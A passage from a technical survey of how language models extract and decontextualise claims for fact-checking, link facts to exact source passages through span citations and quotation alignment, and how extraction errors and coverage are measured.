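For example, "rugby player" is a better description of Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will confirm it. The formula is an ideal, since nobody can count all the supporting documents. It also can't rank rewrites of a false claim, because no document supports any of them.

Gunjal and Durrett first prompt GPT-4 Turbo to identify the claim's main subject and determine from its own knowledge whether several people or things share that name. If so, the model outputs a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. For "Charles Osgood", this might be profession. The name "Julius Robert Oppenheimer" needs no added detail. They then prompt the model to add the detail to the claim, with the original response as context.

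Metropolitansky and Larson object that this method relies on the model's memory and forces it to resolve every ambiguity. The objection is strongest for the first prompt, because a model that has no information about the second Dick Hanley will label the name unambiguous. The method also assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous, which is reasonable for biographies but less so for news.

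### What too much context does to error-finding

One wrong detail makes a whole fact fail, so extra context can make errors harder to locate. Gunjal and Durrett built an artificial test to estimate how often this could happen, using 812 claims from ChatGPT answers:

1. They split the answers into atomic facts.
2. They decontextualised each fact with two prompts, a simple one and a more restrictive one from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system.
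3. They kept the rewritten facts that entailed at least one other atomic fact as well as their own. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a statement that the "Blackpink in Your Area" *compilation* album was released in 2018.
4. For each of these, a language model wrote an article that supported all the facts in the answer except one of the extra ones. In the example, the article would not say that the album was a compilation.
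5. An automatic verifier checked whether the original fact passed against this article while the rewritten one failed.

This happened for 3.9% of all claims with the SAFE prompt and 13.4% with the simple one. Some additions were necessary. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" has to become "In the US, all taxes must be paid by April 15". Gunjal and Durrett therefore reviewed these cases by hand, which left 1.7% of claims for SAFE and 9.6% for the simple prompt.

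Their headline estimate, that about 6% of claims may make errors harder to locate, is the average of these two figures, but the prompts differ widely. A ChatGPT biography of 35 facts would have fewer than one problematic fact with the SAFE prompt and more than three with the simple one. Both figures are estimates of what could go wrong, because the articles were written to expose the problem, whereas real evidence might well mention that the album is a compilation.

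A second experiment tested the opposite danger, that a fact has too little context. It used 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's ambiguous biographies. A verdict on a supported claim counted as correct only if the support came from the right person's page. Gunjal and Durrett also reviewed 25 claims by hand for each rewriting method:

| Rewriting | Words per fact | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims | Minimal | Too much context | Still ambiguous |
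|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| SAFE | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 4 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

Every kind of rewriting helped, and the simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy. The case for molecular facts therefore depends on the results for unsupported claims and on a very small manual review. Even with molecular facts, the verifier accepted about six in ten unsupported claims, so better wording alone does not solve the problem of shared names.

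### Keeping the short fact and its context apart

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) gives the verifier both a short fact and its longer, decontextualised version. In the paper's example, a biography calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The sentence splits into three facts: "He was a director", "He worked in 1930s cinema" and "He was highly influential in the field of directing". Only the one about the 1930s is wrong. Decontextualisation can add the 1930s to the other two, for example by turning "He was a director" into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", and then all three fail.

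Rewriting each sentence before splitting it causes a different problem. In a biography of Tarantino, every rewritten sentence introduces him as an American filmmaker, so the splitter keeps extracting that fact and the biography gets credit for it each time.

In DnDScore, a single prompt produces each fact in a short form and a longer, decontextualised form. The verifier then receives the source document and the long form, labelled as context, but Wanner and colleagues ask it only whether the short form is true or false. It can use "Quentin Tarantino" in the long form to understand "he" in the short form without having to confirm everything else in the long form.

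Wanner and colleagues tried this on biographies written by twelve language models. A verifier given only the short forms accepted 35.9% of the facts. It accepted 47.7% when given the long forms, and 51.6% when given the short forms with the long ones as context. On answers to questions from a Reddit forum, the figures were 70.4%, 77.9% and 90.8%.

Adding context changed 17% of the verdicts on the biographies, almost always from false to true. "She has appeared in several television series" was judged false on its own but true once the context showed that "she" was Susan Sarandon. Only 0.5% of verdicts changed from true to false. One was for "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor", which was judged true until the context showed that the sitcom was *The Matt Payne Show*, in which Perry did not appear.

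A higher score is not necessarily more accurate, though Wanner and colleagues report that human checks on a subset support their findings. Few facts changed from true to false, probably because the verifier checked each biography against its own subject's Wikipedia page, which left little chance of confusing two people with the same name. The experiment shows that context helps the verifier confirm facts with unclear pronouns, but it hardly tests the Dick Hanley problem.

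DnDScore also doesn't check the context. In one case, the long form failed because it gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, while DnDScore correctly accepted the short fact, "He began his wrestling career". But if the biography itself contains such a mistake, DnDScore can catch it only if the extractor lists the name as a separate fact.

### Claimify: when the text has no single meaning

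Some sentences are too ambiguous to rewrite safely. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, discards them. It takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and puts each sentence through three stages. At each stage, the model also receives the question and up to five preceding sentences.

1. *Selection.* The model drops sentences that contain nothing checkable and trims opinion from the others. From "The partnership between John and Jane illustrates the importance of collaboration", it should keep only that there is a partnership.
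2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning and decides whether the context settles the matter. If it does, the model rewrites the sentence. If not, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and discards it.
3. *Decomposition.* The model splits the remaining sentences into standalone facts and puts inferred words in brackets. If the question is about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" can become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

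The brackets show a reviewer which words are not in the original sentence and so deserve more suspicion. Claimify runs the selection and disambiguation steps three times each, and a sentence must pass each step at least twice to continue.

In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for two kinds of ambiguity. *Referential ambiguity* means it is unclear what a word or phrase refers to, as with "they", "the policy" and "next year" in "They will update the policy next year". *Structural ambiguity* means the grammar allows several readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. The model has to judge whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. In this example, they would if the context shows that Company A builds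 solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, but not if it only describes both companies as "environmental pioneers".

The rule for abbreviations and partial names is more lenient. The model writes them out if the full form appears in the question or the context, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Magomere and colleagues took a similar approach with their trained splitter, which may resolve references only from the question and the context. If several reasonable meanings remain, the splitter stops and outputs "Cannot be decontextualized".

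### What discarding costs

Discarding ambiguous sentences prevents the extractor from guessing, but it can remove good facts along with bad ones. Claimify discards the whole sentence even if only part of it is ambiguous. Microsoft Research gives an example from an answer about the floods in Derna, Libya. The sentence reported a U.N. finding that contaminated water had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". It was unclear whether the U.N. or the writer had drawn that conclusion, so Claimify discarded the sentence, including the finding about illness, which a fact-checker would want to examine.

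Discarding sentences that can't be disambiguated seems to lose little overall. Metropolitansky and Larson started with 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers and classed 8% as unusable, for example because they were fragments, preambles or lists of references. After they also removed the sentences that failed disambiguation, 91% were left, so ambiguity alone seems to have removed only about one sentence in a hundred. But they excluded these ambiguous sentences when they measured coverage, so Claimify's coverage results do not include the loss. The excluded sentences may also matter more than their small number implies if models write vaguely about topics they have little information on.

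A milder rule would keep some of them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that has the model skip only the ambiguous part of a statement. For the Derna sentence, this rule would remove the clause about water management and leave the U.N. finding.

An extractor could still keep two facts from the sentence about the two companies without deciding which reading the writer meant. Company A advanced renewable energy and Company B advanced sustainable agriculture, whether each company made progress in one field or both. Some sentences contain no fact that holds on every reading. For example, "They will update the policy next year" yields no usable fact unless the context identifies "they".

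### Does the missing context change the verdict?

People find it hard to agree on whether a fact has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that it does if adding more context wouldn't change the result of the fact-check. The claim that "the court helped secure Bush's presidency" by halting the Florida recount omits the court's name, but only the U.S. Supreme Court fits, so adding the name wouldn't change the result.

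An extracted claim can seem complete but lack the context needed to check it. In an invented example, Jane Doe's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations in an episode of her podcast on electric vehicles. An extractor turns this into "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search then finds that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, as it might, the verifier would reject the claim, even though this evidence does not contradict the original sentence.

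To test for such cases, a model writes *C*max, a version of the extracted claim *C* with as much context as possible. Here, *C*max would add that Smith took this position in the latest episode of Doe's podcast on electric vehicles. The system searches for evidence separately for *C* and *C*max and checks each version against its own evidence. If *C* passes, the system also checks whether the evidence for *C* supports *C*max. There are seven possible results, shown here with Claimify's figures for Google Search:

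| Result | *C* | *C*max | Does the evidence for *C* support *C*max? | Desirable? | Share of Claimify's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already complete | Same as *C* | – | Yes | 16.3% |
| 2 | Supported | Supported | Yes | Yes | 47.6% |
| 3 | Supported | Supported | No | No | 7.9% |
| 4 | Supported | Unsupported | Yes | Yes | 5.8% |
| 5 | Supported | Unsupported | No | No | 6.5% |
| 6 | Unsupported | Supported | – | No | 5.0% |
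| 7 | Unsupported | Unsupported | – | Yes | 10.8% |

If the search for *C*max finds the podcast episode, the John Smith claim gives result 6, because the short version fails and the full one passes. In result 3, the verdict is correct for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence calling Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A page about John Miller, who designs buildings, could support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect". In result 4, the short claim is better because its search found evidence for both versions, while the search for *C*max did not.

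With Google Search, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had a desirable result, compared with 78.4% for the DnD prompt from Wanner and colleagues, 78.3% for VeriScore and 78.2% for SAFE. The difference is statistically significant but small. It is even smaller if only the verdict matters, since the two versions receive different verdicts (results 5 and 6) for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9% of VeriScore's. With Bing, 80.5% of Claimify's claims and 79.3% of VeriScore's had a desirable result, a difference that could be due to chance.

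Even for the best method, context changed the verdict on more than one claim in ten. This figure is approximate because the test can fault a good claim or pass a bad one. If *C*max contains a detail that no web page mentions, *C*max fails and the test gives result 5, which faults *C* even if *C* is good. If no web page mentions Jane Doe's podcast, both versions of the John Smith claim fail. The test records this as result 7, a desirable outcome, even though the short claim is still misleading because it lacks context.

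## Linking each fact to an exact passage

Even when a fact makes sense on its own, a reviewer has to find the passage it came from. This takes a moment in the four-sentence Ruiz source, but in a long report, finding the passage can take longer than judging whether it supports the fact. A span citation points to the exact words, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for them.

A fact taken from a summary can have two span citations. One points to the target text, where the model read the fact, and the other points to the source, which should support it. For fact 5, "The 18 patients withdrew because of cough", the two passages are:

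- in the summary, "18 withdrew because of cough"
- in the source, "Eighteen withdrew, most of them because of cough"

When a summary contains an error, a citation to the summary shows that the extractor reported it correctly, and a citation to the source shows that the summary is wrong. A system that stores only the source citation would miss cases where the extractor silently corrected the summary. *RAG Citations*, a guide from the model developer Cohere, puts both pointers in one record, with start and end positions that mark a phrase in the model's answer and an identifier for the document behind it. When facts are extracted directly from the source, one citation is enough for both checks.

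### Quotations, positions and identifiers

A language model can only produce text, so it has to write the pointer out in some form. For the fact "18 patients withdrew", the options are:

| Form | What the model writes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copied quotation | "Eighteen withdrew" | The model changes a word, or the same words occur twice. |
| Character positions | 49–66 | The model miscounts. |
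| Identifier inserted by a program | Sentence 2 | The sentence contains more than the evidence, or the model invents an identifier. |
| Tagged copy | The whole source again, with tags around "Eighteen withdrew" | The copy drifts from the original, or tags overlap. |

The simplest way to link a fact to its passage is to have the model copy the passage. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), for example, the model gives a reason, the copied text and a category for each passage. But *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) reports that models tend to fix typos, change capitals and even correct false statements as they copy. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.3 70B removed the spaces around the hyphen in "Saint - Gaudens", so searching the source for the copied text found nothing. A short quotation can also match more than one place in the source.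 The word "trial" occurs twice in the Ruiz source, so a quotation of that word alone could refer to either trial.

Character positions are unambiguous but hard for a model to produce, because it processes text as tokens, without direct access to the characters. Even a correct position can point to the wrong text if two programs count differently. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, a guide to an Elixir version of a Google extraction library, gives the example "café au lait". The phrase "au lait" starts at character 5 but at byte 6, because "é" takes two bytes. A program that reads the byte position as a character position returns "u lait".

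Tags can place one passage inside another, which facts 4 and 5 of the Ruiz summary would need. But if two passages overlap only partly, the tags cross and ordinary parsers reject the result.

Semin and colleagues compared these forms on four tasks, none of which had overlapping passages. Models had to find names, grammatical errors, translation errors, and patterns that recur in random sequences of words. If *P* is the set of characters the model marked and *G* is the correct set, then

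precision = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*| and recall = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|.

F1 combines the two. GPT-5-mini had these F1 scores, in per cent, when the category also had to be right:

| Form | Names | Grammatical errors | Translation errors | Recurring patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged copy | 74.3 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| Character positions | 38.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
| Positions, with numbers inserted before each word | 78.9 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |
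| Quotation | 79.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Quotation with occurrence number | 79.5 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |

The recurring patterns are the cleanest test of whether a model can point to an exact passage, because they require almost no judgement. Plain quotations failed there because they did not show which occurrence the model meant, and asking the model to specify the occurrence, such as "the second one", largely fixed this. Translation errors were hard to find in any format. Numbers inserted into the text helped GPT-5-mini a great deal, but with them the smaller Qwen3 8B scored only 33.7% on names, compared with 74.1% with plain quotations. When Qwen could reason before answering, its score for bare positions on names rose from 19.1% to 69.8%. It sometimes numbered the characters one by one, and in some cases it ran out of space before answering.

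Semin and colleagues found tagged copies the most consistent across tasks, but tagged copies require long outputs. For a source of 10,000 characters with 20 passages of 60 characters each, the paper's formulas give about 10,600 characters of output for a tagged copy, 1,800 for quotations and 340 for positions.

The paper also introduces LogitMatch, which prevents the model from altering quotations. When the model opens a quotation, the program allows only a token that occurs in the source, and then only the text that follows it there or a closing quotation mark. This raised F1 on grammatical errors from 15.5% to 23.0% with Mistral Small, but lowered F1 on names from 81.7% to 79.8% with Llama 3.3. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used with GPT-5-mini and other models that don't provide them.

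### What model developers recommend

Two large developers try to avoid having the model copy quotations or count characters. With the feature described in Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits a document into sentences, and the model cites one or more consecutive sentences in a compact internal format. The software then adds the quoted text and its location, which is a character range for plain text but only a page range for a PDF. Users who want smaller units can split the document themselves.

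In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents", but a valid pointer can lead to a passage that doesn't support the fact. Anthropic also reports better citation precision and recall than with prompting alone, without giving figures. Developers often want extracted facts as JSON, a standard format for structured data, but a prompt that demands only JSON may produce few or no citations. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field instead and checking that each line has a citation, because the software does not guarantee one.

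OpenAI's guide to citation formatting recommends blocks, such as paragraphs, as the default unit to cite, because line ranges are harder for the model. In general, the model should write only a block's identifier, and the software should work out what to highlight. The guide's sample prompts tell the model not to invent identifiers, but a program can enforce this more reliably by looking each one up.

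The citation format seems to affect accuracy as well as convenience. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined medical answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 under seven citation instructions. The choice of instruction strongly affected how many citations were valid and how many claims were hallucinated.

Identifiers are somewhat less precise but more reliable. Facts 4 and 5 of the Ruiz summary would both cite sentence 2, which supports only one of them. A reader can quickly tell which one when the identifier refers to a sentence, but not when it refers to a page.

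### Checking a quotation step by step

If the model does copy its evidence, a program can check the copy without another model:

1. *Normalise.* Convert the quotation and the source to lower case and make spaces, dashes and quotation marks uniform. Keep a record of where each character stood in the original.
2. *Search for an exact match.* If the normalised quotation occurs in the source, take the original words at that position.
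3. *Align near matches.* Otherwise, find the most similar stretch of the source and accept it if the similarity is above a threshold.
4. *Settle repeats.* If several places match equally well, use an occurrence number, the expected position or the order of the facts.
5. *Replace, reject or retry.* Replace an accepted quotation with the source's own words. If nothing matches, discard the citation or ask the model again.

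Google's *Introducing LangExtract* presents this mapping to exact positions as a main feature of the library. The Elixir version accepts a near match only if the passage contains at least 75% of the quotation's words in the right order and those words make up at least a third of the passage. When a quotation appears more than once, it assumes that the model lists items in the order of the text, so it matches the second "Ahab" in the list to the second "Ahab" in the chapter. This works for direct extraction, but a summary may present facts in a different order from its source.

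*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, *Jaccard similarity*, in its system, FullCite. This is the number of distinct words that two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. FullCite accepts near matches at a threshold of 0.7.

Suppose the model cites "Eighteen withdrew because of cough" as evidence for fact 5. It has dropped the words "most of them", so the exact search fails. The quotation's five words still appear in order within an eight-word passage of the source. The match covers 100% of the quotation and 63% of the passage, well above both of LangExtract's thresholds. The source sentence has seven different words, including all five in the quotation, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/7, or 0.71, which is just enough to pass FullCite's threshold. The passage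 appears only once in the source, so the program replaces the quotation with "Eighteen withdrew, most of them because of cough".

That replacement changes the verdict on fact 5, which the model's version of the quotation supports but the source's version does not. If the program accepts the near match but passes the model's wording to the verifier, the summary's error goes undetected. The programmer Simon Willison describes a stricter pattern, Matt Yeung's Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies every quotation directly from the document.

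LangExtract's default settings would give a less helpful result here. Before trying a loose match, the library searches for the longest opening fragment of the quotation that occurs word for word in the source, which is "Eighteen withdrew". It labels this match "lesser" to show that the model's quotation continues past the matching words. A reviewer who saw only those two words, without the label, would not learn that the source gives a reason.

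No similarity threshold can separate harmless changes from serious ones, because dropping "not" from a twenty-word quotation can reverse its meaning while leaving 95% of the words intact. It would be sensible to flag any near match that differs in a number, a negation or a word such as "most", even if its similarity score is high.

### Slovak court verdicts

A research group in Prague has used this kind of repair on a large scale. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) set out to extract descriptions of what the offender did from 112,864 Slovak criminal verdicts. One of their methods was to have Gemini Flash 2.0 copy out each description.

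They compared 100 of the model's outputs with the verdicts. Only 26 were exact copies, 71 were 95% to 99% similar, and three were less similar. The average output had 1,257 characters, so a 95% match can contain about 60 wrong ones, enough to change a date or a breath-test result. The program therefore located the passage matching each output in the verdict and saved the verdict's own words. If it found no similar passage, the extraction counted as a failure.

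The saved text is then authentic, but it may still be the wrong passage. In 91.75% of 400 test verdicts, the model's result was at least 95% similar to the passage that law students had marked. The same was true in 84% of 200 verdicts chosen for their difficulty.

In a follow-up, *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) broke the descriptions down into details such as the time, the vehicle and the substance used. Short passages repeat more often than long ones. One drink-driving verdict contains "24 October 2021" three times, once for the drive and once for each of two breath tests.

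Knap and colleagues' pipeline combines two of the formats. The model copies its evidence, and a program aligns the copy with the verdict and wraps the aligned passage in tags with an identifier, such as "s1". Later stages refer only to the identifier, so the model copies each passage only once. The alignment step still has to choose the right occurrence of "24 October 2021". The researchers also acknowledge that tags make overlapping or interrupted passages awkward.

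They tested the pipeline with GPT-5.6 Terra on 200 drink-driving cases and counted a passage as correct if at least half of it overlapped with the one the annotators chose. After they clarified the instructions, the share of correct passages rose from 55.2% to 63.9%, and the share of correct values for seven categorised details rose from 51.8% to 69.6%. The model often found the right value but cited a different passage from the annotators. For the substance used, 92.3% of the values were correct but only 63.9% of the passages. For the status of the driver's licence, 65.5% of the values and 34.5% of the passages were correct. Sometimes there is no passage to cite, because the reader has to infer that the licence is valid when the verdict doesn't mention a ban.

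### Citing before, during or after writing

A model can choose a passage and then write the fact from it, write the fact and citation together, or write the fact and then look for evidence. When the facts are extracted from a summary, the summary's claims already exist, so the model has to find the supporting source passages afterwards. It can still cite the summary passage before writing each fact. An extractor that marks "18 withdrew because of cough" in the summary before writing fact 5 has less opportunity to silently correct the summary's claim.

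FullCite cites during writing. The model answers a question from several documents and follows each claim with a document identifier and a copied passage. Yeginbergen and colleagues tried three versions:

- *Prompt only*: the instructions ask for this format, and nothing enforces it.
- *Constrained*: a program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a passage, and allows only tokens that fit. If the result is invalid, the model tries again up to three times, with more randomness each time.
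- *Repaired*: the model writes freely, and a program replaces near matches with the document's own words.

Yeginbergen and colleagues call the third version "posthoc", but it only corrects quotations that the model has already written. Their comparison also includes *generate-then-retrieve*, which writes the whole answer before adding citations, then searches the documents for the best sentence to cite for each part. ReClaim, an earlier system, uses specially trained models and adds citations during writing.

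The tests used three sets of questions: ASQA (general), BioASQ (biomedical) and ExpertQA (32 fields). The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for the overlap between cited and reference passages. All methods used Qwen3 8B, except that Gemma 3 12B wrote the answers for generate-then-retrieve.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCite, prompt only | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| FullCite, constrained | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
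| FullCite, repaired | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| ReClaim | 58.2 | 44.0 | 33.6 |
| Generate-then-retrieve | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

Asking for exact citations without enforcing them clearly worked badly for Qwen. Yeginbergen and colleagues call FullCite the most balanced method because it also names the document, but it does not get the best passage score on any of the three datasets. There is also no clearly best time to find the passages. Searching for them afterwards did best on ASQA, which has an average of 1.6 documents per question, but poorly on BioASQ, which has five. Results also depended on the model. With Gemma, ReClaim scored 10.3% on BioASQ, and FullCite's repaired version scored 20.9% there, compared with 28.8% for the prompt-only version.

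The jump from 12.8% to 61.9% on ASQA probably came mostly from Qwen citing more often, rather than copying more accurately. The passages it cited in the prompt-only version already closely resembled the reference passages, scoring 88 out of 100 on one measure of shared wording, compared with 93 after repair. But enforcement also made the system decline to answer about 40% of the time on ASQA, when every retry failed.

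A document's position also influenced how often the models cited it. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents. A fact-checking system that shows the verifier only the cited passage would inherit this bias, and the verifier might never see evidence in the fifth document.

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) goes further than citing before writing, because its answers consist entirely of copied passages. Its question-answering system covers more than 100,000 research papers on language processing and uses a small model of 150 million parameters, trained to label each token in a retrieved section as evidence or not. Because the model only labels the text, it cannot alter a quotation.

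The test had 20 questions with five sections each, and 53 of the 100 sections contained nothing relevant. The small model reached a word-level F1 of 53.6%, ahead of the best large language model, GLM-5, at 48.7%. Its precision was much higher (65.4% against 44.5%) and its recall lower (45.4% against 53.8%), mainly because it more often returned no passage. The lead is tentative, since the test is small and Recski and colleagues used the same 100 sections to choose the small model's cut-off for evidence. Still, the result suggests that finding passages does not require a large model.

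### Citation precision and recall

The scores so far measure overlap with a passage that a person or another model picked out. Overlap can be measured strictly or loosely. Recski and colleagues give the example of two relevant passages of 45 characters each, separated by a gap of 10. A model that marks all 100 characters scores zero if the boundaries must match exactly, but has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 if overlap is counted by character.

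A different pair of measures asks whether the citations do their job:

- *Citation recall* is the share of facts that their cited passages, taken together, entail.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support their fact.

Suppose each of the five Ruiz facts cites the right part of the source, and fact 3 also cites "A second trial is planned." The source supports four of the five facts, so citation recall is 4/5, or 0.8. Four of the six citations help, so citation precision is 4/6, or 0.67. (Both figures depend on a verifier, whose own mistakes are a separate problem.)

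Fact 5 lowers both scores even though it cites exactly the sentence that a reviewer needs. These scores suit a system that writes answers and should make only supported claims. When a system checks someone else's summary, a citation that exposes an error is a success, so it is fairer to measure how much the cited passages overlap with those a person chose.

Overlap also has a weakness, because people choose different passages. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) paired each of 186 Czech and Slovak claims from comments under news articles with a relevant document. Two people independently highlighted the smallest part of the document that supported the claim. Language models with 4 billion to 685 billion parameters then did the same by copying out the text.

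When asked to copy passages from the document, Mixtral 8x7B produced invalid output for 61.8% of the claims. The main reason for invalid output was that the supposed quotes did not occur in the document. Larger models generally failed less often, but Llama 3.1 8B had about as few failures as DeepSeek-R1, which is more than eighty times larger.

Jarolím and colleagues compared two sets of passages by pairing passages across the sets to maximise the total overlap, then averaging the pairs' F1 scores. The two human annotators had an F1 of only 48% with each other, while Qwen3 14B reached 56% and DeepSeek-R1 32B 55% with one of them. These scores don't show that the models are better than people at finding evidence, because they leave out every claim for which a model's output was invalid, and those claims may be harder. All the models also agreed less with the other annotator. The scoring also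 ignores common words, including the Czech for "is not", so a passage could omit that negation without lowering its score.

Because human agreement is this low, a model that cites a different passage from the annotator is not necessarily wrong. GPT-5.4 judged FullCite's citations directly and rated their support highly on average, despite their modest overlap scores.

### What a valid quotation leaves unproved

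A quotation can match the source exactly and still be irrelevant. In one example, ACL-Verbatim's models were asked how many training examples remained after downsampling (discarding part of the data) in work on hate speech detection. One retrieved section described a hate speech dataset in detail but never mentioned downsampling. The small model correctly returned nothing, while four others highlighted real passages about labels and dataset sizes that didn't answer the question.

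Partial quotations are harder to notice. The words "because of cough" occur verbatim in the Ruiz source and seem to confirm fact 5. Only the three words before them show that the fact is false. LogitMatch would not prevent this, since the model can start and end a quotation anywhere in the source. Whole sentences are safer than the shortest possible passage, which is one argument for sentence identifiers.

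The correction may also come after the cited sentence. Suppose the Ruiz source had a fifth sentence: "A recount put the number who improved at 58." The third sentence would still contain "61 reported fewer attacks", and a citation to it would be accurate, complete and relevant. A verifier given only the cited sentence would accept the fact, even though the source corrects the number two sentences later.

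People also cite real articles that do not support their statements. Jin and colleagues used their model, Med-V1, to look for such citations in clinical guidelines. They checked 100 of the flagged cases by hand and confirmed a significant proportion, many of them about the effects of treatments.

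## Errors that extraction introduces and how they are measured

A span citation shows which passage the extractor took a fact from, but the extractor can still misread that passage or skip the next one. The table lists the main errors. "Summary" means the Ruiz summary, and the last column assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Error | Text | Extracted fact | Result of the check against the source |
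|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Summary | The trial took place in Madrid. | It fails, and the summary takes the blame. |
| Lost negation | The plant did not leak. | The plant leaked. | It fails if the text was right and passes if the text was wrong. |
| Lost hedge | The update could fix the bug. | The update fixes the bug. | It fails if the source is equally cautious. |
| Lost condition | Customers get a refund if they cancel within a week. | Customers get a refund. | It fails if the source states the condition. |
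| Lost attribution | Einstein recognised that light always travels at a constant speed. | Light always travels at a constant speed. | It can pass even if the text is wrong about Einstein. |
| Omission | Summary | (No fact gives the reason for the withdrawals.) | There is nothing to check. |
| Over-splitting | Summary | Ana Ruiz exists. | It passes and raises the score. |
| Under-splitting | Summary | 61 patients reported fewer attacks and 18 withdrew because of cough. | It fails without showing which part is wrong. |
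| Duplication | Summary | Ana Ruiz led the trial. The trial's leader was Ana Ruiz. | Both pass, so one fact counts twice. |
| Silent correction | A biography gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. | Flaherty was born on 18 December 1949. | It passes, and the error disappears. |

The Flaherty example comes from Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, a set of measures for extraction.

Weakened facts are harder still to catch. The summary wrongly attributed all 18 withdrawals to cough, but the extracted fact says only that "some of the 18 patients withdrew because of cough." This follows from the summary and the source supports it, so it passes both checks and the summary's error is missed. Catching the error requires checking whether the facts leave out anything the summary claims, as well as whether they are correct.

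### Does the target text say it?

The usual measure of faithful extraction is the share of facts that the target text entails:

entailment rate = facts entailed by the target text / all extracted facts.

DecompScore counts the same facts but does not divide by the total.

Whether a fact is judged faithful can depend on how much of the text the judge is given. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, an extractor turned "However, it was not implemented until 1998" into "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998." The fact is faithful, because the preceding sentence names the language. A small model trained to recognise entailment marked it as unproven when given only the original sentence. Across 80 facts, this model's verdicts differed from the researchers' labels 32 times. When the model was also given the question and the surrounding text, they differed 12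 times, partly because the input was often too long for it. GPT-4o's verdicts, based on the same material, differed five times.

The judge's prompt also has to specify which omissions count as errors. Liu and colleagues instruct their judge models to reject a fact that drops "might" or "if", or that turns "most restaurants" into "restaurants". Dropping items from a list makes some facts false but not others. A car that "features" GPS and anti-lock brakes features GPS, but a water molecule "composed of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom" is not composed of two hydrogen atoms.

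The same instructions allow an extracted fact to omit a date or place. "Alice played for Team B" passes as an extract from "Alice played for Team B in 2008" because the full sentence entails it. But if the source gives 2009, the extract no longer contains the wrong date, and checking it against the source will miss the error. Extraction can therefore have a high entailment rate and still lose the details that are most often wrong.

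### Is anything missing?

Coverage can be measured by sentence or by piece of information. At the sentence level, an extractor succeeds if it takes at least one fact from every sentence that contains something checkable. Metropolitansky and Larson use the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" to show why this is too generous. One extractor returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". Another returns one fact for the 50 stars and one for the 13 stripes. Both pass at the sentence level, although the first omits both numbers.

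Their alternative is *element-level coverage*, which breaks the sentence into its separate pieces of information:

| Element | Checkable? | "Iconic" and "numerous" | "50 stars" and "13 stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag has 50 stars. | Yes | Missing | Covered |
| The flag has 13 stripes. | Yes | Missing | Covered |
| The flag is iconic. | No | Wrongly included | Left out |

Element recall is the share of checkable elements that the extracted facts cover. In this example, one extractor covers 0 of 2 and the other covers 2 of 2. The measure detects the weakened fact about "numerous" stars, which would pass an entailment check. It also penalises an extractor for stating opinions as facts.

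To automate this, GPT-4o lists the elements and marks which are checkable. Given a second prompt, it judges whether the extracted facts cover each element, explicitly or by implication. An uncheckable element counts against the extractor only if a fact states it explicitly.

### Saying nothing false and leaving nothing out

Metropolitansky and Larson used these measures to compare four extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four used GPT-4o, so the differences in their results come from the prompts and the steps around them.

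| Extractor | Facts tested for entailment | Entailed by the text | Checkable elements covered | Uncheckable elements kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

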